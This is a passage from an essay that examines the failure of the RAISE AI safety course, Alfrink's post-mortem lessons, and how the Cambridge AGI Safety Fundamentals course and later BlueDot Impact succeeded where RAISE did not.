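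The team believed that nobody specialised in AI safety education, and it wanted to fill that gap. It would advise grantmakers and students, suggest projects to founders, help research organisations recruit, and publish essays and wiki pages.

The idea that the movement lacked guidance had some support. In the debate under *EA is vetting-constrained*, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had called it a priority to develop more experienced grantmakers and mentors for new projects. But she was asking for people with experience, and RAISE proposed to acquire its expertise as it went.

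The funder who had probably prompted the plan objected in the comments. They had recommended that the team build its own model of what had to happen for AI risk to go well, and they called telling other people what had to happen almost the exact opposite. One of their biggest concerns about the course had been that RAISE was telling people what to learn before it understood the problems, and they thought consulting might make this worse.

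The funder thought that people who cannot make progress on the underlying problems should be very hesitant to turn to coordination instead. They quoted an earlier comment by a LessWrong user, Ray, who described people who lack technical skills, notice that others are badly coordinated, and assume that they understand people well enough to fix it. Ray argued that coordination takes as much specialist knowledge as other work, and that each failed attempt to rally people makes the next attempt harder. He advised doing something that is immediately useful to whoever uses it, even if nobody else does.

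Ray's warning is plausible, since people who have joined one failed scheme may be slower to join another, but he gave no examples. It also applies only to planning roles for a whole movement, which achieves little unless many people follow the plan. Helping one student choose what to read, or one organisation recruit, would have been useful even if everyone else had ignored RAISE.

Another commenter questioned the funder's alternative, doubting that anyone knew what had to happen for AI risk to go well, even people who had studied it for years. The funder replied that they mostly wanted the team to think about the question more than it had, including by learning the best models that others had developed. The funder was more worried about the team's intention than its knowledge, and contrasted curiosity about a problem with "trying to look like you are working on the problem".

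The commenter replied that in that case the advice might be dangerous. A team that wanted to look busy could just as easily pretend to build models, and this would be even harder to catch, because there is no quick way to test a model of AI risk against reality. The commenter thought it might be better to suggest concrete short-term projects.

This is a serious problem for the funder's advice, but RAISE's own course had shown that a concrete project does not guarantee feedback either. A short project would have been a better test only if the team had decided beforehand what result to look for and how to measure it.

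A third commenter said the team should have sought more feedback before publishing, and copied the plan into a shared document to annotate it. The team added a note at the top of the plan that acknowledged "sizable criticism" and promised a revision.

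## Which lessons did Alfrink draw, and did a later course bear them out?

Alfrink addressed the lessons in his *RAISE post-mortem* to his former self and warned that other people's experience might differ. Most are about a founder being better prepared before starting. Two years later he added another, after watching a group in Cambridge launch a course that grew quickly. The group had assigned existing material, whereas RAISE had mostly tried to write its own.

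### Advice to a former self

Alfrink's first lesson was not to rely on volunteers. Few of RAISE's volunteers had shown up consistently, so the project gradually moved to paying people. He thought whether volunteers would be reliable depended on the task and on what they gained from it. Distilling papers is a bad task for volunteers because it takes long stretches of concentration and nobody is waiting for the result on a particular day.

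He also advised founders to start with capital, in which he included a network, knowledge of the field, experience of running things, some savings and some proof of ability. In 2017 he knew perhaps 20 people in the Dutch rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. He had 10 to 15 hours a week to spare, no committed co-founder, no contacts among funders and little technical understanding of AI safety. He called the project "downright quixotic" for someone in that position. Habryka made much the same point when he objected to the team's inexperience. But few newcomers could meet all of Alfrink's conditions.

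Alfrink accepted that founders might have to do some unpaid work to prove an idea. But he thought a project that depended on each payment arriving in time had not solved its funding problem, even if it never went broke. He believed there should be long periods when nobody has to worry about money. RAISE never had such a period, since it never had more than two months of funding left.

More established projects have had the same trouble. AI Safety Support, a group that coached newcomers and helped small projects with administration, ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on a grant. Its head, JJ, who was also burnt out, paused it indefinitely and learned a few days later that the fund had delayed because it was short of money itself. A donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming that the fund's silence meant it had concerns. AI Safety Camp nearly stopped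 too. In early 2024 its organisers ran the ninth edition, with 130 participants, without funding, and warned that they could not afford to do so again. The camp still held a tenth edition, with stipends only for people in low-income countries, and *AI Safety Camp 11* announced the next for January to April 2026. For a twelfth, the camp was seeking up to $126,000 for basic costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, was matching donations. Both groups already had the network and track record that Alfrink recommended, so following his advice would not have prevented their funding problems.

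Another lesson was to consult insiders. A fairly successful researcher had told Alfrink that an hour spent influencing a newcomer's next 100 hours was probably worthwhile if it turned up a consideration that doubled the newcomer's impact. Such an hour would add the equivalent of 100 hours of the newcomer's work, and if only one conversation in ten went that well, the average gain would still be ten hours. Alfrink warned that insiders would feel like an out-group and so be hard to respect, and he told his former self to put that bias aside. RAISE had asked researchers which topics to cover, but he did not ask funders what version of the project they would support until after the refusals.

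Alfrink also concluded that he had not been working for impact alone. He had wanted to feel personally relevant, a need he thought everyone has to some extent, and he could have met it much more easily by organising meetups. In LessWrong's jargon, he should have bought "fuzzies" (the warm feeling of helping) separately from "utilons" (units of good actually done). His motives are hard to check, even for him. When a commenter asked why RAISE had seemed a good idea, he gave several practical reasons, then admitted that he was not very good at knowing his true motivations.

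### The best years of a career

Alfrink called his last lesson an untested hypothesis. He thought that careers tend to progress exponentially, so a person's best years might have 100 times the impact of an ordinary year. He guessed that his own best years would not come until his 40s, and that he might do better to spend his 20s finding ways to multiply what he would achieve then.

He had originally compared the best years with the average year, but a commenter showed that this could not be right. Suppose a career lasts 50 years and all its impact, *I*, falls equally in two of them. Each of those years has an impact of *I*/2, while the average year has an impact of *I*/50, so the best years are 25 times the average. This is the maximum for two years in a career of that length, because the best years also raise the average. Even if all the impact fell in a single year, that year would be only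 50 times the average.

The median, the middle value when the years are put in order, does not have this limit. If 48 years have an impact of 1 and two have an impact of 100, the median is 1. The two best years are each 100 times the median but only about 20 times the average. Alfrink changed "average" to "median". Another commenter thought the ratio could easily be infinite, because many people may have no positive impact in more than half their working years, which makes the median zero. One person replied to the correction that the number was a figure of speech and asked for someone to research the real one.

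If impact grew at a steady rate, it would have to grow by about 21% a year for the last year of a 50-year career to have 100 times the impact of the median year. That is remarkably fast, and the last year would have 10,000 times the impact of the first.

Even if careers are this uneven, waiting makes sense for a young person only if preparation is what makes the later years so productive and the work will still be worth doing by then. Alfrink had hurried to start RAISE because of a prediction that the singularity would come around 2032. He later thought he had been too impressed by "the fad of the day", but if the prediction was right, a plan built around his 40s would come too late.

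Alfrink intended to spend the next five to ten years building capital and learning more about what needed doing, to prepare for a possible new venture. A commenter warned him against overcorrecting, because it is hard to stay motivated for that long. He did not wait that long, and had applied to a fund again by December 2021. Another commenter, who had opposed some of RAISE's plans, thought the lessons were broadly correct and was glad to see them tied to a real project.

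### The course in Cambridge

In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to the top of the RAISE post-mortem, asking why AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), was succeeding when RAISE had not. To his surprise, the reason was that the organisers were "simply using existing materials instead of creating their own", more than that they had more money, more time or more senior staff. This made the course orders of magnitude easier to produce and let them concentrate on delivering it. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of it.

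The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, where people with very different backgrounds met to discuss a paper. Newcomers got lost and left, and the most knowledgeable members learned little. In November 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, and offered to put together a curriculum. From January to March 2021 ten leaders of AI safety groups tried the curriculum in two groups of five, led by Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger. Ngo then revised it heavily.

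The organisers expected about 50 applications for the summer round and received more than 250. The round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, and the organisers counted about 120 people who attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

For the round after that, EA Cambridge offered eight weeks of readings and a final project. It put participants in groups of four to six, matched by prior knowledge, and each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half a week. Most of the readings were published papers, blog posts and recorded lectures. The course covered inverse reinforcement learning, on which RAISE had written eight lessons, in the same week as other ways of training AI on human data. It covered iterated amplification, the subject of RAISE's other launch track, the following week, alongside other material.

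When Alfrink posted his note under the announcement of that round, Ngo replied that he was also confused about why he had not thought of reusing material when they talked about RAISE. His immediate reasons for doing so now were that the course copied the format of other effective altruism programmes at universities and that he had no time to write much himself. But he thought it mattered more to start with a specific group of people who had a problem, and then make the smallest product that solved it. He had been thinking about what would have helped his past self the most.

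Ngo's reply also weakens the lesson about insiders. Alfrink had talked to the right person, but the conversation did not produce the crucial consideration. Ngo suggested that in 2019 he was still trying to work out what was going on in AI safety and was not in a frame of mind to teach it.

### Was it the reading list?

RAISE had reused material too, in its prerequisites track and in the lessons adapted from Paul Christiano's posts. RAISE published the Christiano lessons in four weeks, which supports Alfrink's view that reuse saves time. The prerequisites track still fell behind its weekly schedule, because someone had to choose the textbook sections and, later, write exercises and solutions. Reuse made lessons quicker to produce, but it did not give RAISE's students anyone to study with.

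At least ten of the main readings in the Cambridge curriculum came out in 2020 or 2021, after RAISE had closed, and Ngo wrote two of them. In 2017 Alfrink had complained that nobody had rewritten the field's ideas for learners. Researchers had done much of that work by 2021, so assigning existing texts would have been harder when RAISE began, but not impossible, since the curriculum also used work from 2012 to 2018.

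Ngo's explanation fits the timing better. The Cambridge group tested its curriculum on ten people about two months after the first conversation, while RAISE took 21 months to launch its MVP and another month to try measuring what students learned. Alfrink also had specific people in mind, the frustrated would-be researchers around him, but he set out to explain a whole field to them before finding out which part of their problem a small course could solve.

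The weekly groups are the most visible difference between the two courses. In an EA Forum discussion that Clifford started, one participant valued being accountable for the readings and being able to say things that made no sense and have someone correct them. The same person thought that facilitators "probably matter a lot". Others found some of the content weak and wanted more arguments against the standard case for AI risk. The readings were free online, so much of what participants gained by enrolling came from the other people involved. Alfrink had recognised in 2017 that students needed company, but RAISE put most of its effort into lessons for people studying alone.

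EA Cambridge offered each facilitator in the third round $1,000 for two or three hours' work a week. At that rate, 25 facilitators would cost $25,000, nearly as much as the $30,000 RAISE had hoped to use to pay its first staff for a year. EA Cambridge's course could spend money on teaching because it had saved on writing.

The later course also had a researcher to choose the readings and an organisation to run everything else. EA Cambridge already knew how to run discussion programmes, could advertise through other groups' mailing lists, and had funds to send applicants a free book. The organisers thought lockdowns had also raised demand for online courses. Alfrink was probably too quick to set seniority aside, because research experience helps in choosing a few dozen texts from a scattered literature. Reuse explains well how a small team could launch so fast, but it explains much less about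 why so many people applied and kept coming.

### What became of it

The team that had run the course founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to work solely on courses, according to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*. It has since grown well beyond what RAISE attempted. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that it trained 900 people in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by late 2026. By then it had raised $71 million, employed 20 people and awarded $12.6 million in grants. It did much of this with a very small staff. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* describes a team of five, about the size of RAISE's team in Blackpool, training thousands of people a year.

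Several of Alfrink's lessons look sound in this light. BlueDot Impact struggled to find enough facilitators in 2022 and later began hiring people on short contracts to lead five to ten groups each. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support 2024* (2024) records that it received about $5 million in 2024 to cover two years, the kind of long, untroubled period Alfrink had wanted. It also consulted insiders on a scale RAISE never did. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* reports more than 50 interviews with experts before it redesigned its courses.

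The lesson about existing materials has held up less clearly. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that BlueDot was creating a lot more of its own content by mid-2024. By then it had taught the course repeatedly and had ratings for every reading, so it could see where the existing texts failed, whereas RAISE had started writing before it had any students.

This growth does not prove that the courses work. Until 2023 BlueDot did not track attendance reliably and did not know whether students were doing the readings. It has better figures for the June 2024 course, in which 67% of participants attended the eighth session and half submitted a project. BlueDot judged 56% of those projects to be of high quality, which means 28% of all participants submitted one. These figures measure persistence and, to some extent, the ability to produce something.

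The evidence on learning is weaker. Jones described the judgement of participants' understanding, which drew on interviews, exercises and projects, as subjective. Most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. Jones rated the course "okay, but not excellent" on skills such as critical thinking. BlueDot did not test participants before and after the course, so in this respect it had not gone much further than RAISE's trial in April 2019, though it had far more evidence to draw on.

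BlueDot has studied careers more closely, following up the 342 people it offered places on its 2022 alignment course. The course cost £440 for each person offered a place. At the start, 18 of them were working on AI safety. About two years later, BlueDot used online profiles and a survey to estimate that 123 of them, or 36%, were working on it roughly full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. The other 20 had not shown that interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. If all 20 owed their careers to it, the cost was about £7,500 for each. But BlueDot had no comparison group, and the field was hiring many more people over those years.

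In late 2026 BlueDot Impact stated on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". This claim is harder to interpret, because BlueDot didn't define an impactful role or describe how it counted them. The figure measures career changes, and selection could account for a lot of it. In April 2026 BlueDot was rejecting more than half of applicants to its introductory strategy course and about three quarters of those to its course on governing advanced AI. It favoured people who were already applying for jobs, building things or going to events, and some of them would have found work in the field anyway. BlueDot could estimate how many by following applicants it narrowly rejected.

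The courses are also less ambitious than RAISE was. Each takes 25 to 40 hours, whereas RAISE's two launch tracks came to about twelve full days and were meant as a small part of a route to research level. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, written by the organisers of a 14-week technical programme, describes a "massive gap" between introductory training like BlueDot's and technical skill. The organisers were seeking money to fill that gap, so they had reason to stress it, but Alfrink had set out to close roughly the same gap in 2017.
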